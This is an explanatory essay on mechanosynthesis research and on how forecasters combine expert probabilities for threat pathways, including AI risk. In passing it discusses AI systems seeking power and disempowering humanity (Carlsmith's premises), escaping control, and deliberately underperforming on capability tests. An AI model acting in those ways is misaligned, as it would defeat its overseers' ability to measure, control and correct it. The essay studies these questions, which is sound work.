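Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a machine instead presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a bond forms there. Researchers attempt this with a scanning probe microscope, which moves a very fine tip across a surface. The microscope can image single atoms, and its tip can push or pull them.

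Getting the tool to release an atom is a large part of the problem. The tool can't grip an atom as a hand grips a brick, so it has to bond to it chemically. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away. If the wrong bond breaks, the atom stays attached to the tool.

### The theorists' case

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler made the main theoretical case that rigid molecular machines could build products by holding reactive molecules in position. He analysed the machines' power needs and operating speeds in some detail but said much less about the individual chemical reactions.

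Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who built on Drexler's work, tried to fill that gap. Their Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to develop a desktop factory. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures under computer control, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

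In one of the collaboration's papers, which titotal examined closely, the researchers simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but pulling it off again took less energy than leaving it behind, so the tool tended to remove it. A version containing germanium left the carbon in place about one time in five, and a version containing silicon never did.

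A later, more detailed simulation raised the germanium tool's predicted success rate from 20% to 100%. titotal found this hard to believe, though a commenter suggested that the first study had neglected the atoms' vibrations. The rate rose because the researchers changed their method of calculation, and no experiment had shown which figure was closer to the truth.

### Smalley's and Moriarty's objections

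Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought the idea was impossible. He and Drexler argued over two of his objections in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley thought that a reaction involves too many atoms for a machine to control them all in so small a space, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, and that a tool reactive enough to pick up an atom wouldn't release it, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the geometry would favour the intended reaction.

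Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham whose group had spent about a decade manipulating single molecules, objected to the practical details. In 2004 he wrote an eight-page critique of a scheme by Freitas and sent it to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which promoted Drexler's ideas. The physicist Richard Jones introduced the letter on his blog, Soft Machines, in a post titled *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, and published the full 56-page correspondence in January 2005.

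Freitas wanted to grow a diamond handle shaped like an inverted pyramid on the tool molecule, and Moriarty doubted that a crystal would grow that way. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had also suggested bonding the molecule to a broken microscope tip. Moriarty answered that Freitas considered this an inferior tool, because nobody could control exactly how the molecule attached. Moriarty also asked how an experimenter would put down one tool, pick up another and find the same atoms again. He had lost count of his own experiments that failed because a molecule stuck to the tip.

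When Moriarty challenged one reaction in *Nanosystems*, Drexler replied that another could take its place. But Jones thought that each reaction or material researchers ruled out would leave them further from a machine that could build almost anything.

Hal Finney, commenting on the correspondence that Jones published, thought Moriarty was judging a mature technology by the tools of 2005. Drexler had never claimed that anyone could perform the reactions yet. Moriarty replied that the physics of surfaces would limit the shape of any tip, whether someone made it then or in 30 years. One of Drexler's reactions required two tips to reach the same atom together, and Moriarty thought they would be too wide to do so.

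Despite these doubts, Moriarty praised Freitas for proposing something specific enough to criticise. The two agreed to collaborate, though Moriarty said this did not mean he endorsed molecular manufacturing.

### What happened in the laboratory

In 2008 a British public funding body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, gave Moriarty £1.53 million for five years of experiments to test whether diamond mechanosynthesis was possible. The Nanofactory Collaboration announced the grant, and the Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)* notes that Freitas and Merkle's institute was a partner.

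Moriarty later told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few blurry images. Without a clear image, the team couldn't tell whether it had placed an atom. One cause of the poor images was damage to the microscope tip. On silicon, researchers can often repair a tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also took much longer to prepare.

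The team switched to silicon after about a year and had more success. It used mechanical force to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth, but did not add any atoms. It never tested the theorists' prediction about carbon on diamond, because the work had stopped at a more basic problem.

In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty still thought some form of atom-by-atom construction was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow set of materials, with silicon more promising than diamond. His optimistic estimate was that researchers might build small three-dimensional objects this way in about 30 years.

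Since then, a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has made considerable progress on silicon, and Freitas and Merkle have co-authored papers with it. Its researchers turned the microscope arrangement upside down. Tall tool molecules stand on one surface, and the researchers move a broad, flat piece of silicon above them. Each molecule images the silicon and also reacts with it. Because chemists make the molecules to a design, the researchers know their structure much better than that of the end of an ordinary metal tip.

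According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, the company removed individual hydrogen atoms from silicon in 2025. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites and extended some of them into four-atom chains (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures*, 2026). Blue, Morin and colleagues redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

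| Operation, all on silicon | Successful attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 (96%) | Biostasis |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
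| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 (100%) | Blue and colleagues |

These rates are high for single operations but low for manufacturing. The four carbon operations together would succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% each, a sequence of a hundred placements would succeed roughly once in a thousand tries, unless the researchers could correct mistakes. They can inspect the surface after each operation, and Blue and colleagues corrected one kind of error by removing a stray silicon atom. But the work still requires a very high vacuum and temperatures of −196°C or lower, and nobody at the company has reported doing it on diamond. The company is also trying to commercialise the technique and keeps the underlying data private, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

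When the tool pulls away, either its own bond to the carbon breaks, leaving the carbon behind, or the carbon's new bond to the silicon does. In the experiments the first bond usually broke, even though Cowie and colleagues' simple calculation gave it a slightly higher strength, 5.200 electronvolts against 5.139 for the second. Their fuller simulations of the whole movement did predict the right outcome.

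Biostasis argues that these results turn Smalley's two objections into design problems. It takes the standpoint of cryonics, whose supporters have a stake in the answer because they hope nanotechnology will one day revive frozen patients. But it is right about these particular reactions, since the tools did release their carbon where the researchers wanted it.

Moriarty's preference for silicon looks sound so far, and his 30-year forecast runs until about 2044. The theorists' forecasts did worse. titotal quotes a 1999 passage in which Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest and said that Drexler had suggested roughly 2015.

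### titotal's investigation

titotal wrote in September 2023, before any of the company's microscope results. The aim was to find out how far research had come towards the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal followed the Nanofactory Collaboration's four stages instead of making a new division, and went through the collaboration's list of publications, all of which appeared to be theoretical or computational. titotal then emailed questions to Moriarty, whose team was the only experimental group in the project.

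Moriarty answered that the world was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers had been moving single atoms for 33 years, but nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal concluded that the field had barely reached the first stage. At the current rate of research, self-copying factories would take at least 60 years, if they ever arrived, and they probably wouldn't be made of diamond.

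titotal expected AI to speed up some of this work, such as simulations and the analysis of microscope images. People would still have to prepare samples, wait for parts and work out why an experiment had failed. This part of the analysis covered roughly the next decade and assumed no explosive growth in AI's abilities. It also drew on titotal's experience of the AI of 2023, which had helped mainly with coding and grant paperwork.

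titotal called the field "fairly dead" but missed some of the research under way. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post knew of at least two private companies working in the field, and Blue and colleagues cite a 2023 patent on mechanosynthesis by Merkle, Freitas and others. Companies often don't publish until they have something to show, so a search of journals can make a field look less active than it is. Less than three years after titotal described placing a single carbon pair as too hard, Cowie and colleagues had done it almost 200 times, though on silicon. The 60-year estimate was for a whole factory, so this success at the first stage doesn't refute it.

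### Whether human failure limits a superintelligence

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that titotal had answered the wrong question. Kokotajlo accepted that human scientists probably wouldn't build such machines soon, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could build them within a few years.

The two then exchanged rough probabilities. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is physically possible, and titotal gave between 0 and 10%. For a factory made of any material, both gave around 95% or higher, though titotal was unsure how far it could surpass living things. Kokotajlo thought the superintelligences had about a 50% chance of building some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance of building one from diamond-like material. titotal guessed that they would fail. Kokotajlo said he had made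 up his 50% and that, as far as he could tell, titotal's numbers were no better founded.

They agreed that a galaxy full of superintelligences could almost certainly build the factory in a million years if physics allows it. They disagreed about how much insight, computing and experiment the work needs, and how much of each an AI could get in a few years. Kokotajlo argued that nobody knows the amount even to within several powers of ten, so estimates should cover a very wide range.

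The result depends heavily on that range. Suppose the work needs somewhere between 10 and 10 million times as much research as people have done so far, with each tenfold step in between equally likely. A workforce that could do 10,000 times as much would have a 50% chance of success. If laboratory work limited it to 100 times as much, the chance would be about 17%. No experiment has measured either the range or the workforce's capacity.

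titotal expected laboratory work to be the limit. An AI that relied on human laboratories would move at a human pace, and one that wanted an automated laboratory would first need people to build it, which would probably take years. Kokotajlo thought that people working under an AI's direction could go much faster than they do now, and that a specialised automated laboratory might take only a year or two. He was imagining AIs with a whole nation's open cooperation, while titotal was imagining a secret project. They were partly answering different questions, as panels do when nobody has specified the actor and the resources.

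Better theory could reduce the number of experiments, but titotal doubted that it could replace them, because the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for systems of this size and researchers have to use approximations. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that a patient AI could wait weeks or months for a simulation to finish. But running a simulation longer doesn't help if the approximation is wrong, as the misleading bond strengths show. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would find much better approximations.

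Other commenters said that an AI wouldn't need diamond, since it might use engineered organisms or some other material. Yudkowsky commented that he now mostly uses the phrase "covalently bonded", because "diamondoid" makes people focus on the lack of a known way to build with diamond. However, one commenter pointed out that changing the material has a drawback, because stiffness is what would let the machines work with atomic precision. Softer machines would behave more like living cells, in which each operation may fail and constant repair is necessary.

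Critics and defenders of the scenario also disagreed about how much it should matter if one route fails. A critic imagined someone who predicts a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows the boilers are sound, the person predicts the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The critic thought listeners should then be at least a little less worried. A defender replied that the real prediction was sabotage by a very resourceful enemy, and that the boilers were only an example.

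Both positions can be reasonable, because the right adjustment depends on how many other routes there are. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%, and ruling one out lowers it to 30%. If 20 independent routes each have a 10% chance, ruling one out lowers it only from 88% to 86%. But people who rely on the second calculation need some reason to believe in the other 19 routes, as they do whenever a list of routes may be incomplete.

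### What an experimentalist can testify to

titotal's investigation was an informal elicitation. titotal consulted one practitioner, Moriarty, who had publicly criticised Drexler's programme for nearly twenty years. titotal published Moriarty's answers in full, which lets readers check them, but did not ask him for a probability or a range, and nobody scored his judgment on questions with known answers. The 60-year figure was titotal's own guess. More experts were available. The notes of the 2014 interview end with the names of 12 other researchers to consult, though two of them worked at Moriarty's university.

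Even so, titotal consulted someone who had attempted the step himself. The malware pilot and most other studies of AI risk did not require this. Moriarty reported that his team could hardly see the surface it was supposed to build on, a problem absent from the simulations titotal described. Theorists had foreseen other difficulties, and the Nanofactory Collaboration itself listed colliding tools and contamination by stray molecules among its unsolved problems. Such a list doesn't show which problem will stop the work first, which Moriarty knew from experience.

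His evidence is strongest on what went wrong with the equipment of the time. It is weaker on how long others will take, because experimentalists' forecasts have a mixed record. It also can't show that a step is impossible. One group's ten months of work on diamond was a small effort compared with the silicon programme, whose 2026 carbon paper has more than 40 co-authors. That programme also avoided much of the trouble with tips by using designed molecules in their place, a solution that someone experienced with ordinary tips might not have thought of.

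Moriarty is an experimentalist, but his claims about ultimate limits, such as his view that surface physics will always restrict the shape of a tip, are theoretical arguments. Other physicists can check the reasoning without having done the experiments. The company's results don't settle his objection to bringing two tools to the same atom, because its tools work one at a time.

Nobody has seen a superintelligence do research. An experimentalist can say how long it takes to prepare a sample or how often a tip fails, which helps in estimating how fast an AI could work with today's laboratories. But these facts don't show how few experiments a much better researcher would need, or what equipment it would invent.

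## Combining judgments across steps and experts

Moriarty's evidence concerned a single step. To estimate how likely a whole threat pathway is, a modeller has to combine figures for every step, usually from several experts. Different ways of combining the same answers can give very different overall estimates.

### Chains and alternative paths

As in the croissant example, a path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, each conditional on success at the earlier steps:

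P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an expert gives each of four steps a 50% chance, multiplying them gives 6.25% for the whole scenario. At 70% each, the result is 24%, so moderate errors compound. This may have happened to the virologists' errors when they forecast the trial of novices. Errors partly cancel when an expert's estimates are too high on some steps and too low on others, but not when a whole panel shares a bias, such as overrating beginners at everything.

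If several independent paths lead to the same harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one) = 1 − Π(1 − P)

Π means the product of the terms for all the paths. With one path at 6.25% and another at 24%, the result is 1 − (0.9375 × 0.76), or about 29%.

This formula gives the wrong answer when paths share a step. If two paths have two steps each, and every step has a 50% chance of success, each path has a 25% chance and the formula gives a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. But if both paths begin with the same step, a failure there ends both. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps separately, which in this case gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 37.5%.

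They also allow for attackers who must commit to one route because trying it rules out the others. If two routes have a 20% and a 40% chance, an attacker who can try both succeeds 52% of the time. An attacker who can try only one succeeds between 20% and 40% of the time, depending on how often they choose the better route.

### When success at one step predicts success at the next

The alum students who made a usable seed crystal were also more likely than average to grow it. Correlations like this matter more when there are more steps. For example, if half of all actors are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate at each step is 50%. Multiplying that average across four steps gives about 6%. But skilled actors complete all four steps 66% of the time and the rest almost never do, so the overall success rate is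 actually about 33%.

The product formula still works if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Nine in ten of the actors who pass the first step are skilled, so the success rate at the second step is 82%. The rate rises to 89% at the third step and 90% at the fourth, so the probability of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90, or 33%.

Conditioning in this way is difficult for a practitioner who knows only a late step. Bench scientists who know a technique can say how often various kinds of people succeed at it. But to give a conditional probability, they also have to know what kinds of people would reach that step, which depends on earlier steps outside their experience.

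Dependence has the opposite effect on alternative routes. If the same actors can try two one-step routes, the formula for independent routes gives a 75% chance that at least one works. The true figure is 59%, because the actors who fail on one route are mostly those who would fail on the other. Ignoring dependence can therefore understate the chance of completing a long chain and overstate the chance that at least one of several routes works.

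Murray and colleagues reduce the dependence between steps by fixing the type of attacker in each scenario. They arrange the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events influence others. A modeller can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate item with arrows to several steps. Where the cause is unknown, statisticians can use copulas, functions that link several probabilities without changing any of them. Murray and colleagues decided against such advanced methods in their cyber models.

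### The order of combination

A chemist and an engineer estimate the same two-step path. The chemist gives 90% for step one and 10% for step two, and the engineer gives 10% and 90%. If the modeller averages their answers by step, each step comes to 50% and the path to 25%, almost three times the 9% from either expert's own answers. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging the two results gives 9%.

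Averaging the experts' estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages can also give an overall probability that is too low. If the chemist is optimistic and gives 90% for both steps, and the engineer is pessimistic and gives 10% for both, each step averages 50% and the overall probability is 25%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 81% for the chemist and 1% for the engineer, which average 41%.

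Multiplying first keeps each expert's answers together, which makes sense when every expert has a considered view of every step, but less sense when each knows only one. Suppose, in the original example, that the chemist has spent years on step one and the engineer on step two. The best-informed answers are then 90% and 90%, which give 81%. If their experience is reversed, the best-informed answers are 10% and 10%, which give 1%. The same four answers can give any of these totals, so a modeller needs to know which step each expert has worked on.

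Asking practitioners only about the steps they have attempted avoids mixing informed answers with guesses. But then nobody on the panel estimates the whole chain or has to consider how its steps depend on each other, and the modeller has to combine the answers step by step. Murray and colleagues instead keep the same experts for every parameter in a model, partly because estimating one parameter helps with the others. Their experts therefore have to judge some steps outside their own specialities.

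### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The modeller also has to choose an average. Three experts might put a path at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7% and the median is 1%. A third option, the geometric mean of odds, uses the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The three experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.01 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.0136, which converts to a probability of 1.3%.

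The mean is the right choice if the modeller thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct, but it depends heavily on the highest answer. Even if the other two experts had said zero, the 20% answer alone would have kept the mean at almost 7%.

Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but when a panel splits into camps, a small change in its membership can shift the median a lot. The final answers for the hardest task in the malware pilot were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, with a median of 70%. If one of the experts who said 70% had dropped out, the median would have fallen to 54%, while the mean would have moved only from 58% to 55%.

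In the geometric mean of odds, the gap between 0.1% and 1% counts about as much as the gap between 1% and 10%. That suits rare events, where experts often differ by factors of ten. But a single answer of 0% makes the whole panel's result zero.

Murray and colleagues use different averages at different stages. They show the panel medians during the discussion, so that outliers don't skew the summary, but take the mean of their simulated experts' estimates.

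The choice of average matters even when one person makes all the estimates. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that multiplying uncertain conditional probabilities pulls the results towards low risk, because one low input is enough to make the product low. For example, someone might think each of four steps is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. In 11 of the 16 possible combinations, at least two steps have a 10% chance, so the probability that all four succeed is below 1%. The median is 0.8%, while the mean is about 6%.

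The mean is still 6.25%, because the path's probability is 66% in the one combination where all four steps have a 90% chance. The median shows whether the risk is probably small. But the person's overall probability that the path will succeed is the mean, and reporting only the median leaves out the worst cases.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Combining only best estimates discards the ranges that experts gave. Murray and colleagues keep these ranges by using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

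They begin by fitting a curve to each expert's best estimate and range. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they use a variant called the PERT distribution. It has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

For example, if a curve runs from 5 to 45 criminal groups and peaks at 10, its mean is 15. The mean is above the peak because the curve extends further on the high side.

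In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, and combines the values into one estimate of the annual risk. After many runs, the estimates form a distribution that could support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

Each run of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so it multiplies each expert's chain before combining the experts. This keeps an optimist's high estimates together, and the final distribution reflects both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues select each expert with equal probability, but a modeller with performance weights could draw the better-scoring experts more often.

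The simulation captures uncertainty about averages but not variation between attacks. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, and an expert who knew these figures could give a narrow range around it. That range would not show that a single attack could cost about 900 times the average. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total risk when extreme outcomes matter this much, and they recommend modelling those outcomes separately.

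The model also leaves out some connections between parameters. For example, it doesn't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, though more people would presumably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed. Suppose AI is equally likely to change little, leaving 10 attackers with a 1% chance each, or to help greatly, producing 100 attackers with a 10% chance each. The expected number of successful attacks is about five, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives only about three.

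Another error could affect every scenario, because all the models take AI systems' test results as inputs. If testers fail to bring out what a system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly, all the risk estimates will be too low. Running more simulations wouldn't help, because every run would start from the same faulty results. Murray and colleagues suggest that future models represent this possibility explicitly, and expect it to outweigh any other parameter.

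In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the simulations produced higher total risk estimates with the leading AI systems of the time than without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents this finding as tentative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

### The GovAI model

Luca Righetti also used Monte Carlo simulation in the bioterrorism model that GovAI published in 2025. The model covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. It has six parameters, ranging from the number of people who might be able to act to the number of deaths. Righetti made separate estimates for three groups with different levels of scientific training, which avoids some of the error that comes from averaging skilled and unskilled actors.

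Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the annual probability of such an epidemic, with 90% intervals in brackets. The right-hand column assumes that AI systems reach two specified levels of capability and that nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Baseline | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
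| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The medians are close, but the intervals are wide. The top of Righetti's baseline interval is 70 times the bottom, and the ratio is almost 90 with more capable AI.

In Righetti's model, AI would increase the risk even though the two intervals overlap. Four of the six parameters have the same values in both columns, so an error in one of them would shift both estimates in the same direction. The sevenfold increase depends mainly on the other two parameters. Readers who accept the estimates for those two can therefore be more confident in the increase than in either probability.

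Each limit of the reviewers' intervals is the median of the limits that individual reviewers gave, so the intervals don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. If three reviewers gave intervals of 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%, this method would report 0.1–1%, although the panel's views ranged from 0.01% to 10%. A simulation that drew from each reviewer in turn, as Murray and colleagues' does, would show the wider range. The reviewers were also assessing Righetti's analysis, so anchoring may explain part of the agreement between the medians.

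### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump about a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

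In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to argue that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages and multiplying the probabilities. He thought the main error was failing to condition each stage on success in the earlier ones. Silver had probably judged the late stages by how things looked in 2015 rather than how they would look after Trump had kept winning. Even people who know they should condition on earlier successes tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

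Yudkowsky described two further errors. People may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Every added stage therefore lowers the overall probability, and a motivated sceptic can add stages to lower it further. The market's 74% estimate implied chances of roughly 90% and 80% for Trump's two remaining stages. Yudkowsky thought those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the market. He recommended not using the method at all.

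Trump's success doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The Alignment Forum's wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. It objects to the 50% probability assigned to each late stage, given success at all the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work by multiplying the chances of avoiding each of a long list of possible failures. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought there was only one likely way for cryonics to work. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted the answer to be high enough to justify signing up.

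Kaufman conceded that conditioning is hard. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard using Kaufman's own figures, which gave only about a 3% chance that a person's preservation would go well from start to finish. The commenter argued that if it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case most of the later obstacles would be smaller too. To account for this, Kaufman would have had to reconsider about 30 probabilities, each in light of all the ones before it.

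Kaufman defended the method in general by saying that businesses use it all the time. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate the share who get through each stage and multiply. He said this works much better than guessing the total. But these businesses can measure each stage on many visitors, and no such data exist for most steps in a threat pathway.

He also thinks that going through the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go more smoothly than it will. The 2025 trial of laboratory novices fits that view, because every group of forecasters overestimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Although dividing an outcome into stages can make it seem too unlikely, considering only the outcome can have the opposite effect. Kaufman asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy,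 and neither he nor Yudkowsky had a systematic comparison.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of the method in AI risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper considers a catastrophe caused by highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power over people, and divides it into six premises about the period up to 2070. In 2023, superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment estimated the probabilities of the same premises.

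| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
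| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith tried to address the objections to multiplying probabilities. The report restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because Carlsmith chose the figures to be consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Carlsmith also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

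Even if the six probabilities are right, 5% is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith thought this might add a percentage point or two. Low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The superforecasters' figures are a real example of why the order of combination matters. Their median estimate of the probability that all six premises were true was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives only about 0.2%, as Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

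Such a gap can appear even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. For example, one forecaster might give two premises 90% and 10%, a second 10% and 90%, and a third 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. The fivefold gap in the superforecasters' figures therefore doesn't prove the multiple-stage fallacy.

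In response to a separate, more direct question, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%. The later deadline and the different definitions could explain why this is higher than 1%, but so could the smaller number of stages.

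The superforecasters' 40% for the last premise is also hard to interpret. Whether permanently disempowering humanity would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith notes, and a good record of predicting events doesn't make someone an authority on it. Without that premise, the product of their medians is 0.5%.

Carlsmith had earlier collected comments from a dozen other reviewers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Estimating each premise separately shows where such disagreements come from. Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, where Carlsmith gave both 40%. Those two differences lower Thorstad's total by a factor of 32,000 relative to Carlsmith's, and the other four premises lower it by a further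 factor of only about seven.

Some reviewers didn't fully believe the overall probability they got by multiplying their estimates for each step. One was surprised to get 0.4% and would have predicted a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six probabilities, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. Neither could tell from the arithmetic whether the product or the intuition was wrong. A commenter noted that leaving a factor off the list has the same effect as giving it 100%, so people shouldn't hesitate to give a listed factor a very high probability.

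Soares (2021) called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses their models as examples of opposite approaches. Carlsmith's is conjunctive, meaning that all the conditions must hold for a catastrophe to happen, while Soares's is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions is enough. If a good future also needs many things to go right, multiplying their probabilities will make safety look unlikely, just as multiplying the probabilities on Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look unlikely.

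A disjunctive model can exaggerate risk as easily as a conjunctive one can understate it, as the title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Someone who lists 20 independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance will conclude that there is a 64% chance at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each is 1%, the combined chance is only 18%. People who avoid giving very small probabilities will tend to make this error, and each extra route they list makes it worse.

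## Confidential answers and what can be published

Carlsmith's reviewers made their probability for each premise public, so readers can see where they disagree. Publishing the same detail about a weapon is harder to justify, because a detailed record of where a dangerous project would fail or succeed could help someone attempt it. But readers can't check an elicitation unless they see the questions, answers and reasons.

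Suppose a bank asks ten locksmiths how likely a burglar is to get past each of its six doors. The average for each door shows which one is weakest, even if no locksmith explains how to open it. If the bank publishes only the overall chance of a burglary, burglars learn very little, but another locksmith who doubts the figure can't tell which door the others misjudged.

### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the blueprint for a nuclear bomb, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard, because a capable group may be able to work out the details. Drawing attention to a powerful idea that is already public creates an attention hazard.

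Attention hazards are especially relevant to estimates for single steps. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and an expert ranking could shorten the search. Bostrom warns that when defenders focus better on their greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions become more useful to an adversary. A table of probabilities can therefore be hazardous even if it contains no instructions. But Bostrom set out to catalogue possible harms and did not weigh them against the benefits of publishing.

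*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that if a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and that this piece may be tacit knowledge rather than an experimental result. Organisers invite practitioners largely for their tacit knowledge, so a practitioner's written reasons may be both the best evidence for an estimate and the riskiest part to publish.

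The hazard also depends on who might misuse the information. Publishing it gives little to the few sophisticated attackers, who probably know it already or could rediscover it, but could help the many unsophisticated attackers who might never find it on their own. Studies of whether AI helps novices are mostly about unsophisticated attackers, which is a reason for more caution.

Secrecy can also hinder defensive research and make errors harder to correct. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because no antitoxin existed for it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about how different the toxin was and whether existing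 antitoxins worked. Withheld expert estimates could be just as wrong, and outsiders would be unable to correct them.

### What studies have published

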